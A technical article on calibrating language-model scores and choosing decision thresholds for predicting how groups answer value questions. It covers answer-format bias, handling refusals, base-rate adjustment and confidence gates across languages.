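*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that offers three question types. "Noul" asks for the probability that a proposition is true, "Choice" asks the model to choose among listed options, and "Score" uses an ordered scale. The test had 365 items built from 92 problems whose correct probability can be worked out from the information supplied, for example by using counts or Bayes' rule. For each item, Porcedda averaged ten answers per question type and compared the result with the correct probability.

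Noul was off by 8 points on average, Score by 11 and Choice by 24. Choice tended to give very high probabilities to propositions that were only somewhat more likely than not. A threshold fitted to one question type may therefore not suit another.

Porcedda's explanation is that Choice leaves out a third possibility, "uncertain", and rescales the other two. In one example, the model's hidden probabilities are 0.400 for true, 0.367 for uncertain and 0.233 for false. Dropping the middle one gives 0.400/(0.400 + 0.233) = 0.632, so a proposition with a probability of 40% appears to have one of 63% and wrongly crosses the 0.5 threshold. Reversing this distortion reduced Choice's average error from 24 points to 12. Porcedda doesn't claim that Jev works like this, and the items were probability problems, not value questions. But rescaling the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens discards the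 probability of hedged answers in the same way.

### Which method predicts individuals best

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers. The models received descriptions of real respondents and predicted their votes in one American and two German elections, along with their answers to seven questions about social and cultural change in the United States.

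The study measured how well predictions agreed with individuals' answers, not calibration, so it can't show which method gives the best-calibrated scores. For methods that return probabilities, the researchers compared the most probable answer with the person's own. They measured agreement with the F1 score, averaged over the answer options. The table shows how much four of the other methods improved on reading the first token, after adjusting for model and answer format. The last column shows how consistent the larger models' answers were when the researchers reversed the options or labelled them with letters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

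| Method | Gain in F1, three election surveys | Gain in F1, social change | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | reference | reference | 0.27 |
| First token, only allowed answers | 0.05 to 0.08 | -0.03 | 0.53 |
| One answer in a fixed format | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then one answer in a fixed format | 0.14 to 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Stated probability for every option | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

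A single answer in a fixed format did best in the three election surveys. Reasoning before answering did best on social change and was slightly ahead in the pooled results from all four surveys. Both methods need repeated sampling to produce a score. Stated probabilities were close behind, provide a score in one call, and best matched the shares within groups overall. Kambhatla and colleagues' results on stated percentages are consistent with this. Stated probabilities are therefore a sensible first choice for setting a threshold.

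The case against token probabilities is weaker than it appears in the table. Token probabilities produced more invalid answers, which counted as wrong, and with larger models their results could be comparable. More importantly, taking the most probable answer to a yes/no question is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. A method whose scores rank people well but are all too low would do badly in this comparison, but might do well with a fitted threshold. The surveys were also limited to politics in two Western countries. If the service offers both kinds of score, the safest course is to compare them on the same held-out responses (human answers the model hasn't been trained on).

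### Applying a threshold to a hidden probability

Some services return only the answer. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may still make it possible to apply any threshold.

Before computing probabilities, a model gives each token a raw number called a logit. With two possible answers, the score depends only on the difference between their logits:

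score = σ(logit of yes − logit of no), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The score reaches a threshold t when the difference is at least ln(t/(1 − t)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5, 0.85 for 0.7 and 1.39 for 0.8. Some services let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Subtracting 1.39 from the logit of "yes" makes the model answer "yes" only if its original score was at least 0.8. Thresholds below 0.5 require a positive constant, such as 0.85 for 0.3.

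Suppose the hidden logits are 2.0 for yes and 0.9 for no, so the score is σ(1.1) = 0.75. Without an adjustment, the user sees "yes". Subtracting 1.39 from the yes logit lowers it to 0.61, which is less than 0.9, so the user sees "no" and can infer that the score is below 0.8. Subtracting only 0.85 leaves the yes logit at 1.15, which is more than 0.9, so the user sees "yes" and can infer that the score is at least 0.7.

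The method requires that the service accept such constants, that each answer be a single token, and that the model always return the more probable of the two answers and never anything else. Adding the same large constant to both answers helps prevent other outputs without changing the difference between the two.

Each decision takes one call once the threshold is known, but fitting the threshold takes more. Testing nine candidate thresholds on 200 held-out questions takes 1,800 calls. A binary search, in which each call halves the range where a question's score could lie, locates every score to within about 3 points in five calls per question, or 1,000 in all.

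Plaud and colleagues show that some tasks need only one call per question, with thresholds that vary by question. They tested this on four open models with reading-comprehension and exam questions, where they could check the results against the real probabilities. One call per question was enough to estimate how miscalibrated the hidden probabilities were, and the estimate was much more accurate than one based on the models' stated confidence. Stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the hidden probabilities, though this result doesn't show that it is worse calibrated.

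They could also recalibrate the models in this way. Temperature scaling, a common method, multiplies every logit difference by the same factor. With one call per question, it achieved over 98% of the improvement available with full access. However, it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and never moves other scores across 0.5, so it can make a model more or less confident but can't correct one that leans towards one answer.

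### Refusals and hedged answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer, more often on sensitive subjects. In Huang's study of 20 moral dilemmas, 4.3% of replies were flagged as refusals, mostly on two veterinary dilemmas. Refusals also depend on settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about these two dilemmas in two configurations, but none in a third that gave it a reasoning budget.

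In 118 of 121 flagged replies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the question but declined to put a moral matter on a numerical scale. Two dilemmas about assisted suicide accounted for 81 of the replies. A different response format might have produced usable answers.

Researchers treat such cases in different ways. Huang left them out of the scores, and Ahnert and colleagues counted every invalid answer as wrong. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the researchers repeated the request and told the model to choose one of the options. The choice can matter more than the threshold. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 68 right and refuses 20, and the true answer to 14 of those 20 is no:

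| Treatment of refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 68/80 = 85% |
| Count them as "no" | 82/100 = 82% |
| Count them as wrong | 68/100 = 68% |

Scoring each refusal as 0.5 is not neutral, because a threshold of 0.4 turns every refusal into a yes and a threshold of 0.6 turns every refusal into a no. If refusals are left out, the threshold is fitted mainly to the less sensitive questions. It is usually best to put refusals in a separate category, report its size for each group, and have a person or a second method decide those cases. If the model answers when asked again, that answer should be labeled, because pressing a model to choose changes the wording of the prompt.

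Hedged answers are easier to handle in free text. Huang had models state in their own words what they would do, and two other models, from different companies, then classified each reply as favouring one course, favouring the other or making no clear commitment. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They disagreed on 159 replies, always about whether the reply made a clear commitment and never about which course it favoured. Hedging was therefore uncommon, but these models were giving their own judgement, and a model that has to speak for a whole community may have better reason to hedge.

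### How the format moves the cut-off

Even when a model answers every question, the form of the question can pull it towards a particular word, towards the first or last option, or towards agreeing. This is answer-format bias. Huang describes it with a simple formula:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here p is the probability that the model endorses a course of action. The stance θ runs from −1 to 1 and comes from separate ratings of how acceptable that course and its alternative are. The pull of the format, m, takes a plus sign when the format favours endorsement and a minus sign when it works against endorsement. If the width s is small, p jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around θ = 0, and if s is large, p changes gradually.

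Suppose a model leans slightly towards accepting divorce, with θ = 0.10 and s = 0.25, and the format pulls it towards the word "no" with m = 0.20. If the question is "Do you approve of divorce?", the pull lowers the probability of acceptance to σ((0.10 − 0.20)/0.25) = σ(−0.4) = 0.40. If the question is "Do you oppose divorce?", accepting divorce means answering "no", so the pull raises the probability of acceptance to σ((0.10 + 0.20)/0.25) = σ(1.2) = 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers "no" to both questions, so the same stance counts as rejection in the first wording and acceptance in the second.

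The effect depends on how close the stance is to zero:

| Stance θ | Without a pull | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| −0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Only the middle row's decision changes with the wording. The pull moves the cut-off on the stance scale from 0 to 0.20 in the first wording and to −0.20 in the second, so any stance between −0.20 and 0.20 gets a different decision depending on the wording. A bias check based on uncontroversial questions can therefore find almost no bias, even if the model is easily swayed on contested ones.

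Even a confident answer can depend on the wording. With s = 0.03, the same stance and pull give a probability of 0.03 in the first wording and more than 0.999 in the second. Such values are realistic, since s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 in Huang's fits and the pull of the answer word reached about 0.4 in some models.

### Evidence for the pull

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. They worded each question in two ways, so that the same choice was "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. For example, one version asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and the other asked whether to stay in it. Most models leaned towards "no", so their decisions changed with the wording. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the wording made a difference of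 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

The models were also more biased toward inaction over action than people were. This separate bias concerns the content of the choice, so swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't remove it.

Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, but the version without that training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

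Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Five models answered questions in English, German and Polish, first by choosing between two neutral options, such as "valid" and "void", and then by answering yes or no. In English, all five gave the answer equivalent to "no" more often in the yes/no form, by 31% to 203%. For GPT-4o, its share rose from 37% to 63%. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" rather than disagreement, because four of the five also answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" more often than they had chosen the second neutral option. But "no" to that question means agreement, so it corresponds to the first neutral option, which all five had chosen more often than they answered "no". The figures therefore fit a tendency to reject the statement at least as well.

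In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. In German, one Mistral model's "no" answers more than tripled, while GPT-4o's fell by 24%. Language may not be the cause, because Braun used seven tasks in English and only one each in German and Polish, all with legal texts and none about values. Still, a pull measured in English may differ in size or direction in another language.

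Huang's study is the largest of the three, with 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. It tested ten models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed. Huang independently varied the verb (approve or oppose), the order of the answers and their labels to separate bias towards a word from bias towards a position. Every configuration showed at least one bias clearly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias.

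A common audit is to word a question with "approve" and then with "oppose", and check whether the answers agree. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning would pass, since switching the wording made almost no difference (−0.08). Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and balanced the labels and their order. The model now favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. This bias was at least 0.16 with every other set of labels in this test. A bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled it out in the ordinary yes/no format. Claude Sonnet 5 and two other GPT models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

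The size of this hidden pull depends on how one reverses the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 for GPT-5.6-Luna and was no longer clearly different from zero. Even so, passing an audit in yes/no format doesn't make a model safe to use with other labels, such as the options of a typed interface.

Reasoning can reduce bias, but not reliably. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring the last option but still favoured a particular word. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones, so no standard correction fits them all.

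These three studies asked models for their own judgement rather than a prediction of a group's answers. Predictions seem to have the same problem, because the first-token answers in Ahnert and colleagues' simulations agreed poorly when the order or labels of the options changed. It is still an open question how large the pull is when a model predicts the moral views of a particular community.

### Balancing the wording before fitting

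A threshold can compensate for a constant pull. In the divorce example, a neutral stance scores σ(−0.20/0.25) = 0.31 in the "approve" wording, so a threshold of 0.31 gives the same decisions as 0.5 would without the pull. If the prompt, model and language never change, fitting a threshold to that one prompt may be enough.

The fitted threshold then includes the bias of the wording used to fit it. In the "oppose" wording, the neutral point is 0.69. Keeping 0.31 there would count every statement with a stance above −0.40 as accepted, including many that the model's own ratings place clearly on the side of rejection. The same error occurs within a single dataset if some statements are positive ("Divorce is acceptable") and others negative ("Divorce is wrong"). If the bias differs between two languages, their fitted thresholds will also differ, even when the speakers hold the same values and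 the model has learned those values equally well.

It is therefore better to balance the wording before fitting the threshold. For each statement, one asks the model whether most people in the group would accept it and whether most would reject it. Each question is asked twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. The score is the average of the four answers, each expressed as a probability of acceptance, so a 0.30 probability of "yes" to the rejection question counts as 0.70.

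Averaging works best on the logit scale, where the pull cancels exactly if Huang's formula holds. The two divorce questions have logits of −0.4 and 1.2, which average 0.4 and give a score of 0.60, the same as without a pull. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.585, which is slightly too close to 0.5. However, the averaged probability is always on the correct side of 0.5, and this method is the only option when some sampled scores are exactly 0 or 1, because their logits are infinite.

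This requires four times as many calls, and the reversed question must be the opposite of the first. Someone without an opinion on divorce may neither approve nor oppose it, so two "no" answers can be sincere. Asking whether most people would choose "acceptable" or "not acceptable" in a survey that offers only those two answers avoids this problem. Some models also overlook negation, as Microsoft's decision model mostly did in the Lithuanian survey. If a model gives the same probability of "yes" to both questions, the average is exactly 0.5 for every statement, and no threshold can separate the statements. The four scores should therefore be checked separately before they are averaged. The effect of labels should also be checked, since Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models'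 moral judgements.

### Correcting with a content-free prompt

A correction that takes less work is to measure the pull directly. One replaces the statement in the usual prompt with something empty, such as "N/A", and treats the resulting score as the effect of the format alone. Huang traces this idea to Zhao and colleagues (2021), who developed it for prompts that contain a few solved examples.

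In the divorce example, a blank statement with a stance of zero would score 0.31 in the "approve" wording, a logit of −0.8. The divorce statement has a logit of −0.4. Subtracting the blank statement's logit from the divorce statement's gives 0.4, so the corrected score is 0.60, again the same as without a pull.

This correction needs no human answers and only one extra call for each prompt format and language. It may be the only practical option for a small community with 30 held-out responses, which are too few to fit a threshold reliably. It also quickly shows when uncorrected scores aren't comparable across languages, for example when the blank prompt scores 0.5 in one and 0.2 in another.

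The correction relies on the blank statement being neutral, which is hard to verify. "N/A" may push a model towards "no" or make it refuse to answer, and another blank, such as an empty line, may give a different score. Averaging the logits from several blanks reduces the dependence on any one of them, but a wide spread between them is a reason not to use the method. The correction also assumes that the model's bias towards one answer is the same for every statement. It can't remove a bias caused by a statement's content, such as the lean towards socially desirable answers that Chapala and colleagues measured, because a blank statement has no content to trigger it. It also doesn't account for how many people in the group say yes or which error is worse, so the corrected scores still need a threshold fitted to human responses.

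## Why the best cut-off differs between populations

The best threshold can differ between groups even with the same model, prompt and objective, for four main reasons. The groups may have different base rates that the scores don't reflect. The scores may all be too high or too low in one language. Scores may also be too close to the middle or to the extremes. Finally, the model may rank one group's statements less accurately than another's.

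The examples below show each cause separately, using invented groups of 200 statements. In each group, the model gives only four different scores. The reference group has calibrated scores and a base rate of 50%.

| Group | The four scores | Real share of yes at each score | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best accuracy at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% | 80% | 80% |
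| Fewer yeses | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 69%, 37%, 10%, 3% | 80% | 85% |
| Scores too low | 0.69, 0.37, 0.10, 0.03 | 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Squeezed scores | 0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 | 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Weaker ranking | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% | 65% | 65% |

In the group where people accept 20% of the statements, a threshold of 0.8 gives the best accuracy. In the group whose scores are too low, a threshold of 0.2 gives the same accuracy as in the reference group. Squeezing the scores toward 0.5 reduces accuracy at higher and lower thresholds, but not at 0.5 itself. When the scores rank the statements less well, no threshold gives more than 65% accuracy.

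### Telling the causes apart

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a hospital adopts a risk model from elsewhere. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two numbers that help to locate the error. Both come from fitting an equation to cases with known answers:

ln(odds of yes) = a + b × ln(odds implied by the score), where the odds are p/(1 − p).

The intercept a, estimated with b fixed at 1, is 0 if the average score matches the share of yeses. It is negative if the scores are too high overall and positive if they are too low. The slope b is 1 if the scores have the right spread, below 1 if they are too extreme and above 1 if they are too moderate. Ranking needs its own measure, the AUROC. For the invented groups, the results are:

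| Group | Intercept | Slope | AUROC | Average score of real yeses | Average score of real noes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fewer yeses | −1.39 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Scores too low | 1.39 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Squeezed scores | 0 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Weaker ranking | 0 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A different base rate and a general shift in scores both appear as an intercept other than 0, but the last two columns distinguish them. If only the base rate differs, real yeses and real noes have the same average scores as in the reference group, but their proportions differ. If the scores have shifted, both averages move in the same direction.

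One constant corrects either problem, but it still helps to know which one is present. The base rate depends on the statements as well as the people, so a correction for it stops working when someone adds a batch of more controversial statements. A shift caused by the language or the answer format should persist as long as the prompt stays the same. A survey may also provide the base rate without labels for individual statements, but it can't be used to detect a shift.

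In real data, the causes usually occur together, and the base rate alone can then mislead. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed with data from patients of whom 31% had the disease. The model's predicted risks were too high for patients in Innsbruck (intercept −1.04), although 44% of them had the disease and this higher base rate would suggest that the risks were too low. The predictions were also too extreme (slope 0.63), and the AUROC was only 0.69. A doctor who lowered the threshold because the disease was more common there would have caused more false alarms.

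The paper mentions a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a detailed curve of scores against observed frequencies. According to the paper, estimating the intercept and slope is enough for smaller samples.

### Adjusting for the base rate

Suppose the scores are calibrated on pooled data with a base rate of p0, and one group has a base rate of pg. Suppose also that the scores of yes cases have the same distribution in the group as in the pooled data, and that the same holds for no cases. Let L be the number of times more common a given score is among yes cases than among no cases. Bayes' rule says that the odds of yes equal the base-rate odds multiplied by L. In the pooled data, where a score of s is correct,

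s/(1 − s) = [p0/(1 − p0)] × L.

In the group, L is the same but the base rate is different, so the correct probability q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [pg/(1 − pg)] × L.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

q/(1 − q) = [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − p0)/p0] × [pg/(1 − pg)].

For the highest accuracy, the decision should be yes when q is at least 0.5, which means that q/(1 − q) is at least 1. The threshold t on the original score is therefore given by

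t/(1 − t) = [p0/(1 − p0)] × [(1 − pg)/pg].

If the pooled rate is 50%, a group with a rate of 20% has t/(1 − t) = 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4, so its cut-off t is 0.8. A group with a rate of 80% has t/(1 − t) = 0.25, so its cut-off is 0.2. If the pooled rate is 30%, the cut-offs for the same two groups are about 0.63 and 0.10.

The formula also works when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a false yes is three times as bad as a false no, the right-hand side triples, and the threshold for the 20% group rises from 0.8 to 12/13, or about 0.92.

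For balanced accuracy, the best threshold on correct probabilities is the group's own base rate. Converting this back to the original scores gives t = p0 for every group, so the best threshold doesn't depend on the group's base rate, as long as the assumptions hold. In the group with fewer yeses, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the most accurate value, increases accuracy from 80% to 85% but lowers balanced accuracy from 80% to 70%. The model then correctly predicts "yes" for only 45% of the statements the group accepts, down from 80%.

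Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the same correction but applied it to the scores instead of the threshold. They trained a neural network on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes, then varied the mix in the test data. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 20% it raised accuracy from 90.3% to 92.2%, and at 50% it made no difference. The gains were modest because the network separated the classes well, so few scores were near the threshold.

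The paper also estimates an unknown base rate from unlabelled cases. The procedure starts with the old rate, corrects every score, averages the corrected scores to get a new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. The estimate was 14.7% when the true rate was 10%, and 21.4% when the true rate was 20%.

This procedure needs no labels from the community, but it treats every difference in scores as a difference in base rate. For the invented group with fewer yeses, it correctly estimates a base rate of 20%. In the group whose scores are too low, people accept half the statements, but the procedure moves the estimated rate from 50% towards 0 and every decision becomes no. A few dozen human answers would be enough to reveal an error this large.

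The formula also assumes that yes cases have the same score distribution in every population, and that no cases do too. Elkan makes the same assumption in proving an equivalent formula, but it is doubtful for values. The few statements that a strict community accepts are probably the least controversial ones, not a random sample of those that a permissive community accepts. The strict community's yeses will then have unusually high scores, and its noes will include many statements with middling scores. The formula still gives a reasonable starting value, which can be checked against the average scores of real yeses and noes.

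### When no adjustment is due

If the scores are already calibrated within a group, the most accurate threshold for that group is 0.5, whatever its base rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) advises checking that the base rate implied by a system's probabilities matches the base rate in the data people use it on.

If the scores already reflect a group's base rate, adjusting the threshold for it counts the base rate twice. Suppose a better prompt lowers the scores in the group with fewer yeses to 0.69, 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03, which match the observed shares. A threshold of 0.5 then gets 85% of decisions right. Raising it to 0.8 because only 20% of the statements are acceptable makes every decision a no and reduces accuracy to 80%.

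It is hard to know in advance which base rate a language model's scores imply. The models were not trained on a labelled set of value statements with a known share of yes answers, and the prompt usually names the group. In *Signal or Spurious Cue*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a country's name adds to a model's predictions. They gave five models ten of a respondent's survey answers and asked for probabilities for that person's other answers, on topics such as unwanted neighbours, qualities to encourage in children, and protest. The respondents lived in China, France, Great Britain, Italy, Jordan or the United States.

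Adding the true country reduced the Brier loss, a squared error that runs from 0 to 2 here, by 0.040 on average. The reduction was 0.144 for one question about neighbours, but the loss grew slightly for one about children. The researchers had selected questions for which country was informative, so the average gain on other questions may be smaller. Scores that respond to the country's name already reflect part of the difference between countries, so a full base-rate adjustment would overcorrect.

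The country name shifted the models' forecasts even when it carried no information. Lyu and colleagues also gave the models a randomly chosen country and, in one version, stated that the choice was random. The forecasts still moved towards the answers typical of that country, by about a fifth of that country's difference from the six-country average. Stating that the choice was random had no detectable effect. A wrong country label in a dataset can therefore distort the scores.

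Language models can understate how much societies differ. The closest study on this, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), used survey ratings from more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. They rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing, laughing or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. Four models then estimated the average rating in each named society, and their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings. The study used average ratings and fitted no thresholds, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for yes/no scores.

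If a model reproduced half of a difference in base rates on the logit scale, half of the adjustment would still be needed. For a pooled rate of 50% and a group rate of 20%, the full adjustment multiplies the threshold's odds by 4, which raises a threshold of 0.5 to 0.8. Half of the adjustment multiplies the odds by 2, which raises it to 0.67. In practice, one can estimate the group's intercept with the prompt that will be used, instead of guessing how much of the difference the model reproduces. An intercept near 0 means that no adjustment is needed.

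### Scores that shift with the language

A shift in a model's predicted probabilities changes decisions even when the model ranks cases well. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million British patients. The models had almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other selected 110.

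The answer format can cause such a shift in language models. In Braun's study, the model Gemma gave answers equivalent to "no" more often when the options were yes and no instead of two neutral options. The share rose from 12% to 29% in English, from 45% to 51% in German and from 4% to 27% in Polish, although the tasks also differed.

In the same study, the pull towards "no" improved accuracy where a model had given many false yeses and reduced accuracy where it had given few. A shift can therefore offset a base-rate error, and removing the shift can expose that error, so the threshold needs refitting after any change to the prompt.

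On norm questions, the four models in the study of 90 societies rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If a model's yes/no scores were similarly biased, a threshold of 0.5 would produce too many "no" predictions.

The language of the prompt also changes the scores, but not always because the model has better information about the speakers. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the languages of the original survey. The predicted differences between societies grew, but when they combined four societies with four languages, the extra variation matched the real differences better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a particularly clean test because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English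 or in Arabic.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested models on the World Values Survey in five countries and found that their agreement with people also changed significantly with whether the models reasoned before answering and whether the researcher sampled their answers. An apparent difference between two countries may therefore come from differences in procedure, and scores are comparable only when obtained in the same way.

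### Squeezed and extreme scores

For squeezed scores, the required change in the threshold depends on the objective. The table gives the thresholds that produce the same decisions as in the reference group:

| Threshold on calibrated scores | When scores are too low | When scores are squeezed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

When scores are too low, every threshold moves by the same amount on the logit scale, so one constant is enough for all objectives. When scores are squeezed, the threshold of 0.5 stays put, and the others move further the higher they are.

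Suppose a false yes is four times as bad as a false no, which calls for a threshold of 0.8. In the reference group, the 50 statements scored 0.90 become yes. Five of these are wrong, and the model misses 55 real yeses, so the total penalty is 4 × 5 + 55 = 75. In the group with squeezed scores, no score reaches 0.8, so the model misses all 100 real yeses and the penalty is 100. Scores that are too extreme are just as harmful here. If the logits were twice as large as they should be, the statements with a real chance of 70% would score 0.84 and also become yes, and the penalty would again be 100.

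A fitted threshold of 0.67 corrects the decisions for squeezed scores, but only for this relative weighting of false yeses and false noes. A different weighting needs its own fitted threshold. The average score also remains an unreliable estimate of the group's share of yeses.

Recalibration solves these problems together by replacing each score with the probability from the fitted equation. In the example, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 2, so the odds are squared. A score of 0.75 has odds of 3, which become 3² = 9, giving a recalibrated score of 0.90. The usual thresholds then apply. Temperature scaling would be enough here, since only the slope is wrong.

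"Squeezed" can mean several things, and fixing one may worsen another. The answers from Abels and colleagues' value personas varied too little between people in the same country. In the norms study, the estimates varied too little between societies, but within each society they varied more from one behaviour to another than people's ratings did. A model like that could need more moderate scores in every country, because its slope is below 1, and still understate how much the countries differ.

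### When the model ranks one group less well

In the group with weaker ranking, no threshold gives an accuracy above 65%. Recalibration would change the four scores to 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. These are the correct probabilities, and readers can see from them that the model's predictions are not very informative for this group. But recalibration would not change the order of the scores, so the best possible accuracy would still be 65%.

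If a model understates the differences between societies, there may be no threshold that gives the correct decision on every statement for a given country. Suppose that, on average across countries, 65% of people accept statement 1 and 35% accept statement 2, but in one country the figures are 45% and 55%. A model that reproduces half of each difference gives that country scores of 0.55 for statement 1 and 0.45 for statement 2. The correct decisions are no for statement 1 and yes for statement 2, but any threshold that accepts statement 2 also accepts statement 1. Because the model reproduces the worldwide order of the statements, its rankings are least accurate for the countries that depart most from that order.

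The norms study shows signs of this. For a typical behaviour, the correlation between the models' estimates and the real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. It was higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. After correcting for each society's general level, the researchers found larger errors in less developed societies. Much of that pattern disappeared once they accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

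A threshold can compensate for poor ranking only by withholding more decisions. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a small conventional classifier to judge whether tweets in 12 African languages were positive, negative or neutral. They then added two languages that were not in its training data, Oromo and Tigrinya. With a confidence threshold fitted to the 12 languages together, the system labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets without human help. Only 34% and 38% of those labels were correct, about the same as guessing among three answers. Thresholds fitted to the two languages sent 97% and 95% of the tweets to a person. This prevented most of the errors but did not improve the classifier's predictions in either language.

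### One confidence threshold in 51 languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on using a fixed threshold across languages. The study tested a confidence gate, which acts on a model's top answer only if the answer's probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the gate handles alone, and selective error is the error rate among those cases.

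The task was intent classification, in which a model reads a request to a voice assistant and chooses what the user wants from 59 options, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The researchers sent 1,000 requests, each in 51 languages, to three typed decision interfaces: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. The question and options stayed in English, and the gate's threshold was 0.9. The researchers fixed the main analysis before sending the requests.

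In one example, a user asks Siri for the time. The OpenAI model chose the right intent in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. The gate therefore acted only on the English request.

To separate confidence from accuracy, the main measure uses only requests that the model answered correctly in both English and the other language. It is the share of these requests that the gate handled in English minus the share it handled in the other language. Averaged over the 50 other languages, this gap was 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points across the three interfaces, and the gate handled a larger share in English in all 150 comparisons. On the OpenAI model, the gap ranged from 2 points for Russian and Japanese to 37 for Javanese.

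| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on requests correct in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| English's lead in coverage at 5% selective error | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
| Gap after translation into English | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
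| English's lead at 5% selective error after translation | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

The gate's main drawback was that it sent requests to a person even when the model had chosen the right intent. On the OpenAI model, this happened with 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% in English. Errors were rare among the requests handled automatically, with a selective error of at most 8.2% in any language. Lower accuracy in other languages explains only part of the difference in coverage. When the researchers reweighted the results as if 75% of answers were correct in every language, coverage was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher in English.

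#### Why calibration error missed the gap

Expected calibration error, a standard calibration check, showed nothing unusual for the OpenAI model. It is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the differences between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The error was 4.0% in English and ranged from 2.2% to 5.7% across all languages, with no detectable difference between English and any other language.

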